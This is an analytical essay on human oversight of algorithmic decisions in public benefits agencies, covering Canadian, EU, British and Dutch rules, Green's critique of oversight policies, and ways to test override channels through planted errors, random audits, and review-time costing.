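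Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in place since 2019, covers systems that assist an official as well as those that decide alone, so a federal department can't avoid it by adding a human. The department scores each system's likely impact from level I to level IV. Software may make the final decision at levels I and II, but a human must make it at levels III and IV. The government revised the directive in June 2025 and gave departments a year to make older systems comply.

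### Green's case against oversight policies

The best-known criticism of this approach is Green's 2022 article, which surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and found three strategies. Some policies restrict decisions made solely by computer, as Article 22 does. Others require that officials keep the discretion to depart from a result. A third group requires meaningful human input, usually through training, explanations and the authority to override.

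Green thinks all three strategies fail. A ban on solely automated decisions doesn't cover the many tools that only advise, and an agency can avoid the ban by adding a superficial human review. Giving people discretion to override results doesn't help if they override the wrong ones. The third strategy is the most serious attempt, but Green found little evidence that training or explanations make people good at catching an algorithm's errors.

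Green therefore argues that if people can't do the oversight a policy asks of them, the policy makes a flawed tool look safe. An agency that couldn't defend an unreliable risk score by itself can say that a caseworker always checks it. When something goes wrong, the caseworker takes the blame, in what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. The Dutch regulator's draft records a similar warning from a 2024 discussion involving Green, that human intervention can be a band-aid on a broken process.

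He would require the agency to justify using an algorithm for this decision at all before it adopts the tool. If the agency planned to rely on human oversight, it would also need evidence that the proposed oversight works, for example from an experiment with its own staff. The public could then review these justifications, and the agency couldn't adopt the tool without democratic approval.

### Replies to Green

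The call workers in Allegheny and the Colorado teams in Grimon and Mills's trial did better than Green's evidence would suggest, so people can sometimes oversee algorithms if they have independent information and time to use it. This weakens Green's diagnosis that people can't, but it hardly affects his remedy, since an agency with evidence that its oversight works could present it and get approval.

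A better objection is that the remedy is hard to carry out and can delay useful tools. Most small agencies could not run a trial as large as the one in Colorado. If a tool reduces injuries to children, as Colorado's seems to have done, children go without that protection while a county spends two years collecting evidence. Nobody requires similar evidence for the existing human process, even when it is worse.

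Green's requirement is easier to defend when it is proportionate to the harm a tool could do. A tool that can cut off a family's income needs a trial, but one that shortens the queue for a library card doesn't. Even a modest trial, with a few dozen staff and some deliberately wrong results, would be more than most agencies have done.

I also doubt that democratic approval would protect unpopular groups. Australian ministers approved Robodebt, and the government liked its promised savings. The evidence that officials kept out of the proposal would have helped. Green's requirement to produce evidence seems more valuable than the other requirement, a vote.

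Even a well-justified tool will make mistakes about some people. If a claimant's file lists another worker's wages, she needs an official who can correct it this week, and a public hearing held before the agency bought the software can't do that. Green's scheme is therefore better as an addition to individual review than as a replacement for it.

Existing law has moved a little in his direction. M-25-21 and Canada's directive require an assessment of the tool, and Huq's version of the duty to inquire would require an authority to ask whether the tool is reliable. None of the three requires an agency to prove that its officials notice errors.

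### Sixty cases an hour

Suppose a statistical model recommends suspending benefits, and an official approves 60 of its recommendations an hour. She has been trained, her override button works, and no suspension takes effect until she approves it. But she spends only one minute on each case, while the Colorado teams that Eiermann and colleagues recorded took about 12 minutes.

An official who has to review 60 suspensions an hour can read about five files properly, at six minutes each, and glance at the other 55 for half a minute each. Under Article 22, those 55 suspensions are probably automated decisions, which would be unlawful unless national law authorised them and provided safeguards. The SCHUFA ruling supports the same conclusion if she almost always follows the score.

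She does fairly well on the British list. She has the authority, the training and the right place in the process, but she can't take the relevant data into account in half a minute. Her five careful readings don't make the other 55 reviews meaningful, because the ICO doesn't accept spot checks. The agency could still suspend the benefits in many cases, as long as it gave everyone the four safeguards. A claimant might therefore be better off if the agency admitted that the review was nominal.

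The Dutch guidance deals most directly with the problem of an official who has one minute per case, since it counts workload as part of the test. From December 2027, the agency could say that she had the competence, training and authority required by Article 26 of the AI Act. A claimant's lawyer would reply that the "necessary support" the article also requires includes time, and a court would have to decide. In Canada, she would formally satisfy the rule that a human makes the final decision. Green would ask for evidence that an official catches the model's mistakes in one minute per case, and the agency would struggle to find any.

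The time an official spends on each case doesn't by itself determine whether her review is meaningful. A minute would be plenty if she only had to check that a name and date of birth matched a death certificate. But an official with an hour for each case would still fail the British and Dutch tests if she couldn't change the result. Australia's aged care assessors are in that position, and the country's override bill is meant to end it.

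A claimant is unlikely to know any of this, because the letter has an official's name on it and doesn't mention the other 59 cases. The agency's computers usually record when the official opened each file and when she approved the suspension, so a regulator who asked for those times could see how long she spent on the case.

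## How to design and test an override channel

An agency can easily count how often officials override a result, using the same logs that show how long they spend on each case. But it can't tell from the count alone whether officials catch mistakes.

### What an override rate of 2 percent can mean

Suppose two agencies each produce 100,000 automated results a year, and officials in both override about 2 percent of them. Assume for simplicity that nobody changes a correct result.

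| | Accurate tool, attentive staff | Unreliable tool, inattentive staff |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong results | 2,100 | 20,000 |
| Detection rate | 95% | 10% |
| Overrides | 1,995 | 2,000 |
| Wrong results left standing | 105 | 18,000 |

A third agency could have a tool that is never wrong and staff who wrongly reverse 2 percent of its results. The override rate is d × e + f × (1 − e), where e is the share of results that are wrong, d is the detection rate and f is the false reversal rate. Nobody can work out all three from the override rate alone.

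Real figures are just as ambiguous. An external audit of VioGén, Spain's system for assessing the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95 percent of cases. EDPS (2025), the EU institutions' data protection supervisor, notes that this may reflect trust in the tool but also raises doubts about the officers' independent judgement. Careful officers using an excellent tool could produce the same figure as careless officers using a poor one.

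The count also misses unrecorded disagreement, such as the informal changes to risk scores that American pretrial officers described to Riley. Some defendants had no score to override because they never had the required interview. Pretrial officers suspected that jail staff avoided arranging interviews by falsely reporting that defendants had refused them.

Changes in the override rate are more informative than its level. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025), in *Rethinking the Loop*, recommend that senior staff investigate sudden drops in overrides. The tool may have improved, but a manager may also have discouraged overrides, or the queue may have grown. A rate of zero is also suspicious, but only once an official has handled enough cases. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper about software development, argues that someone who never overrides a machine known to make errors isn't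 reviewing it. But if 2 percent of results are wrong, an official who has handled 20 cases has a 67 percent chance of having seen no errors.

### Planting known errors

The most direct way to measure how well officials detect errors is to give them results that the agency knows are wrong. Airports do something similar with Threat Image Projection, which inserts fictional threats into X-ray images of luggage at unpredictable times and immediately shows screeners whether they caught them. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens suggests "mystery shopping" with misleading data or results, and ICO's *Human review*, part of the British regulator's audit toolkit, lists it as an option.

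A benefits agency could run such a test in five steps:

1. Write realistic case files and have experienced officials agree on the correct result for each.
2. Give some of the files a wrong result, for instance by changing an income figure or leaving out a relevant fact.
3. Mix them with correct results in a copy of the system that can't send letters or stop payments.
4. Give officials the time and records they would have on a normal day.
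5. Count how many wrong results they change, and how many correct ones.

Suppose staff catch 30 of 200 planted errors, a detection rate of 15 percent. With p = 0.15, n = 200 and z = 1.96, a standard formula for the 95 percent interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n),

which gives roughly 11 to 21 percent. The agency can be confident that these officials miss most of the planted errors.

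The formula treats the 200 attempts as independent, but if ten officials each saw 20 errors, one careless person could account for many of the misses. With a modest correlation of 0.1 between attempts by the same official, the 200 attempts give about as much information as 70 independent ones, and the interval widens to about 8 to 25 percent.

How staff handle the correct results in the queue matters just as much. If the same staff change 40 of 800 correct results, their false reversal rate is 5 percent. Their overrides would then reduce errors only if more than a quarter of the tool's results were wrong.

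Planted errors may not resemble real ones. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in psychology papers and asked several AI systems to find them. The best system caught 71. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of which Litvak had made by deleting information instead of inserting a mistake. People may perform differently, but a test made up only of wrong figures could easily make officials look better at catching errors than they are. Errors found in a random audit are a better model for planted ones than errors from successful appeals, which may be easier to spot than average because somebody already noticed them.

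Officials may also recognise the test, because a fictional claimant has no history with the agency and doesn't answer the phone. If they do, they will probably read more carefully than on a busy afternoon, and they will be more alert if a fifth of the results are wrong than if 2 percent are. But at a realistic 2 percent, an agency would need 10,000 test cases to include 200 errors, which would take more than 3,300 hours at 20 minutes per case. Most agencies will have to use a higher error rate and accept that the measured detection rate is probably too high. The test can also make the detection rate too low, because phoning claimants is a good way to catch mistakes and officials can't phone a fictional one.

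Test cases are harder to recognise in the live queue, but a false suspension could reach a real person. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) accepts planted anomalies only where they don't affect individuals or harm the operators' performance. Even harmless tests take up time that could go to people waiting for a decision.

The test deceives staff as well. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens warns that monitoring can make officials less willing to question an algorithm, which would defeat the purpose of the monitoring. An agency can reduce this risk by telling staff that it runs tests, without saying when, and by using the results to improve screens and training. It shouldn't discipline anyone based on a test of 20 planted errors, because an official who catches 15 percent of errors in the long run would usually catch anywhere from one to six of the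 20.

### Checking real decisions

An agency can also draw a random sample of real cases and have a second official decide each one without seeing the automated result or the first decision. Reviewing 300 results that officials had accepted would be enough to distinguish the two agencies with the same override rate. The agency with the accurate tool would expect to find fewer than one error, and the agency with the unreliable tool about 55.

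The sample should include results that no official saw. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), an experiment with a language model, points out that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers. If the software sends staff only low-confidence results, they cannot correct mistakes in the high-confidence ones.

EDPS gives the example of sampling 10 percent of logs, including both favourable and unfavourable results. But precision depends mainly on the number of cases sampled. Ten percent of 100,000 results is far more than the agency needs to estimate an overall error rate, while 10 percent of 500 is only 50 cases. The agency needs to sample a larger share of cases from small groups, such as claimants with a rare disability, to see whether the tool fails them in particular.

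A second official can also be wrong, or can reasonably disagree about how much help someone needs. The agency can estimate this by having two people independently re-decide some cases and counting how often they differ. An individual risk score can't be checked against a correct answer, so the agency has to compare many scores with what happened later. Like other audits, sampling usually comes too late to protect the people in the sample, and it may never reach anyone else.

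Other records help locate the problem:

- **Decision times.** An acceptance after 20 seconds shows that nobody read a 40-page file, but an hour proves little, because the official may have been at lunch. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens suggests working through the process with staff, using synthetic data if necessary, to estimate how long a review takes.
- **Differences between officials.** If officials get similar cases at random and override 2 percent on average, someone with 500 cases would normally make between 4 and 16 overrides. Forty would need an explanation, though that official might be the only one reading the files.
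- **Successful appeals.** The agency can check whether the decisive fact was already on file when an official accepted the result. If it was, the official missed an error. If it arrived with the appeal, even a careful official might not have caught it.

### Design measures and the evidence for them

Agencies have used several of the measures that might improve an override channel, but using a measure is different from testing whether it helps.

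| Measure | Example in a public agency | Main support for it |
|---|---|---|
| Judging the case before seeing the result | Child welfare teams in Douglas County | Laboratory experiments |
| Equal effort to accept or reject | None among the systems examined here | Argument |
| Protected time | Douglas County's meetings, at about 12 minutes per report | Research in other fields, and argument |
| A second reader | Nevada's two checkers for each AI draft | Laboratory work and argument |
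| Power to pause a harmful decision | The hold option in IPIC | Argument |
| Named recipients for warnings | The Home Office team responsible for IPIC | Case histories such as Robodebt |
| Feedback on reversed cases | Monthly error reports from the Home Office's review unit | Airport practice and argument |

**Judging first**, before seeing the automated advice, has the most experimental support. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban cite a 2024 experiment by Agudo and colleagues in which wrong algorithmic advice swayed people less if they had already made their own judgement. In *First Impressions* (2026), a study of shoppers, AI summaries had the most influence when people saw them before customer reviews, and often changed nobody's opinion when people saw them afterwards.

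The same effect can make officials ignore good advice. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) analysed 206 disagreements between an AI and 27 participants. The odds that participants would adopt the AI's answer fell by 42 percent for each extra point of confidence in their own answer, on a five-point scale, after allowing for whether either answer was correct. This may help explain why the score changed so few decisions in Douglas County, where teams also made their own judgement before seeing it.

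Recording that first judgement also helps an auditor tell whether an official who accepted a result agreed with it or gave in, which is normally impossible to know. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains that researchers can infer reliance only when the person's initial decision differs from the advice. They can then count how often people abandoned a correct decision for wrong advice, and how often they kept a wrong one despite correct advice. Judging first suits risk scores and recommendations better than benefit calculators, since working out every grant by hand would defeat the purpose of the software.

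Requiring **equal effort** to accept or reject the system's output would remove the imbalance in IPIC, where only rejections need a reason. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends documenting reasons for agreement as well. But making officials stop and think may not be enough. In the laboratory study *Engaging with AI* (2025), reflective questions encouraged people to question an AI's reasoning, but people still tended to follow the AI when it was wrong.

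Officials need **protected time**, not just an instruction to be thorough. The EDPS checklist includes a maximum workload per shift, no other duties during oversight, and breaks for people making distressing decisions. Studies of aviation suggest that time pressure worsens automation bias, but an agency would have to vary caseloads at random to learn how many more errors its own staff catch with more time. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) did something similar with an AI reviewer that checked drafts against companies' financial statements. The reviewer caught 32 percent of planted defects with one lookup, 48 percent with three and all of them with nine. People might gain more or less from extra checking.

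**A second reader** helps most when the two people make different mistakes. If each independently catches 60 percent of errors, together they catch 84 percent. If they miss the same ones, the second adds nothing. EDPS distinguishes sequential review, in which the second person sees the first decision, from parallel review, in which neither sees the other's. Parallel review prevents the second reader from deferring to a colleague. But if either reader can change a result alone, two people who each wrongly change 5 percent of correct results will together wrongly change almost 10 percent. The agency therefore needs a way to settle disagreements.

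A second reviewer may not catch a wrongful decision, because both reviewers can share their employer's priorities. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) describes an experiment by the European Commission's research centre with 1,400 professionals working on recruitment and lending. They were no more likely to follow recommendations from a fair AI system than from an unfair one, and tended to put the company's interests before fairness. Two benefits officials under pressure to cut spending might therefore both approve the same wrongful refusal.

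**The power to pause** can apply to one case or the whole system. The EDPS checklist recommends "stop-the-line" authority, which lets operators halt a system they suspect is faulty without fear of reprisal. The agency using the system also has to decide what happens to people during the pause. Claimants keep receiving payments if the pause delays a suspension, but they get nothing while it delays a new award. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban suggest that agencies consider presuming claims valid when they can't review results in time. This protects people from delay, but the agency will pay some ineligible claims and should decide beforehand whether to try to recover the money.

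A warning is less likely to get lost if it goes to a named person. That person needs the authority to change the system and a deadline for answering. An agency could test this by asking a few officials to report a known fault in a test system and timing how long it takes for someone to confirm it. The Robodebt royal commission found many reasons to want such a channel, but an inquiry into one failure can't show how well a particular channel would work.

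**Feedback** to officials should include cases from random audits as well as appeals. People rarely challenge a decision that wrongly favours them, so officials who hear only about successful appeals will learn to correct harsh results but not lenient ones. Airport screeners find out immediately whether a threat was real, but a caseworker may wait months, so the feedback has to include enough of the file for them to remember what they thought at the time.

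### Recommendations for American benefits agencies

Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban wrote *Rethinking the Loop* for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a nonprofit that works on digital rights, and the Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub, which supports advocates fighting technology-driven benefit cuts. The paper draws on existing research, the organisations' experience and a workshop with officials, experts, advocates and benefit recipients.

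Its central recommendation is to involve people long before a caseworker sees a result. Recipients, frontline staff and developers should help decide whether the agency needs an algorithm at all, then take part in buying, testing and monitoring it. Recipients should be paid for this work, and it shouldn't count against their eligibility for benefits. They can spot things that staff can't. For example, when software matches records from several databases, a recipient will know immediately if one belongs to someone else.

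For individual decisions, the report recommends that agencies:

- state whether staff may replace a result completely or only adjust it within a margin
- show staff the original data alongside the system's interpretation
- tell staff about known bugs and how accurate the system is for different groups
- avoid rewarding speed
- keep a human-only process ready in case the system fails.

If a tool regularly underestimates the care that people with cerebral palsy need, senior staff should fix the tool instead of expecting caseworkers to correct every result.

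The report says that existing research "does not provide concrete answers" about which oversight techniques suit benefits work, and that nobody yet knows what training staff need. It therefore advises agencies to monitor whatever they choose. Its introduction nevertheless claims that human oversight improves outcomes, citing Green, who doubts it. A later chapter correctly says that people who consider algorithmic advice don't necessarily make better decisions. In November 2026, *Beyond accuracy* still called for tests of actual reviewers' decisions and studies inside public bodies.

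### What review time costs

An agency with 100,000 results a year needs about 3,300 hours to review each for two minutes, or about 33,000 hours to review each for 20 minutes. If each employee has 1,600 working hours a year for reviews, the agency needs about two people for the two-minute reviews or 21 for the 20-minute reviews.

The effect on savings depends on how long the work took before. Suppose officials previously spent 30 minutes on each decision, or 50,000 hours a year.

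| Review | Hours a year | Change from the old process |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes for every result | 3,300 | 93% less |
| 20 minutes for every result | 33,300 | 33% less |
| 20 minutes by each of two readers | 66,700 | 33% more |
| 20 minutes for the 15% of results that refuse or reduce a benefit | 5,000 | 90% less |

These figures leave out software, training, audits and appeals. A projected 93 percent saving in staff time is probably based on two-minute reviews, even if the business case describes the review as thorough. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban also warn that the resources needed for oversight will probably offset the efficiency gains agencies hope for, and that agencies should account for those resources when deciding whether to buy a system.

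Longer reviews can still save an agency time. Suppose 10 percent of 100,000 results are wrong, and staff catch 15 percent of the errors in two-minute reviews but 60 percent in 20-minute reviews. With the longer reviews, staff catch 4,500 more errors and spend 30,000 more hours, or just under seven hours per extra error caught. If correcting an error later would take ten hours of letters, appeals and repayments, the agency comes out ahead, as long as staff don't also change many more correct results to wrong ones.

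This calculation is biased against claimants who never appeal. A wrong refusal that nobody challenges takes up none of the agency's time, but the claimant may lose their flat because of it. An agency that counts only its own hours will therefore spend too little on review.

Reviewing only refusals and reductions, as in the table's last row, is a sensible compromise when wrongly denying a benefit does the most harm. A random sample can catch some overpayments. But if the tool wrongly awards someone too little, the result may look like an ordinary approval, so the sample needs to include ordinary approvals as well.

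### When no override channel is enough

Overrides can't make up for a tool that is wrong too often. If 20 percent of its results are wrong and staff catch 15 percent of those errors, 17 percent of the results will still be wrong, even if staff never overturn a correct one. To get that down to 2 percent, they would have to catch 90 percent of the errors. The EDPS checklist recommends keeping a system out of use if it needs frequent human intervention to work correctly or avoid harm.

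An override channel also cannot repair an unlawful method, such as Robodebt's income averaging. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban doubt that algorithms are suited to questions such as whether someone intended to deceive the government. A caseworker can talk to a claimant about an undeclared job, but a fraud score does little to help the caseworker establish what the claimant intended.

Some automated decisions cause harm before anyone can intervene. EDPS gives the example of a system that selects people for arrest and search. Releasing a wrongly selected person after an official checks the case doesn't undo the arrest. An agency could require the check first, but if there isn't time for one, it shouldn't let the system trigger the action.

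A test may also show that officials have no useful information beyond what the tool already uses. If so, more training or a larger override button is unlikely to help. Green's demand for evidence before adoption is reasonable for any tool whose safety depends on its reviewers, and an agency without the money for those reviewers can't provide that evidence.

Rejecting the tool doesn't automatically protect claimants, because the old process may make more mistakes or leave people waiting for months. The agency should test the tool and the old process on the same cases where it can. It should also keep enough trained staff to return to manual decisions, so that stopping the system doesn't create a backlog like the one in Arkansas.
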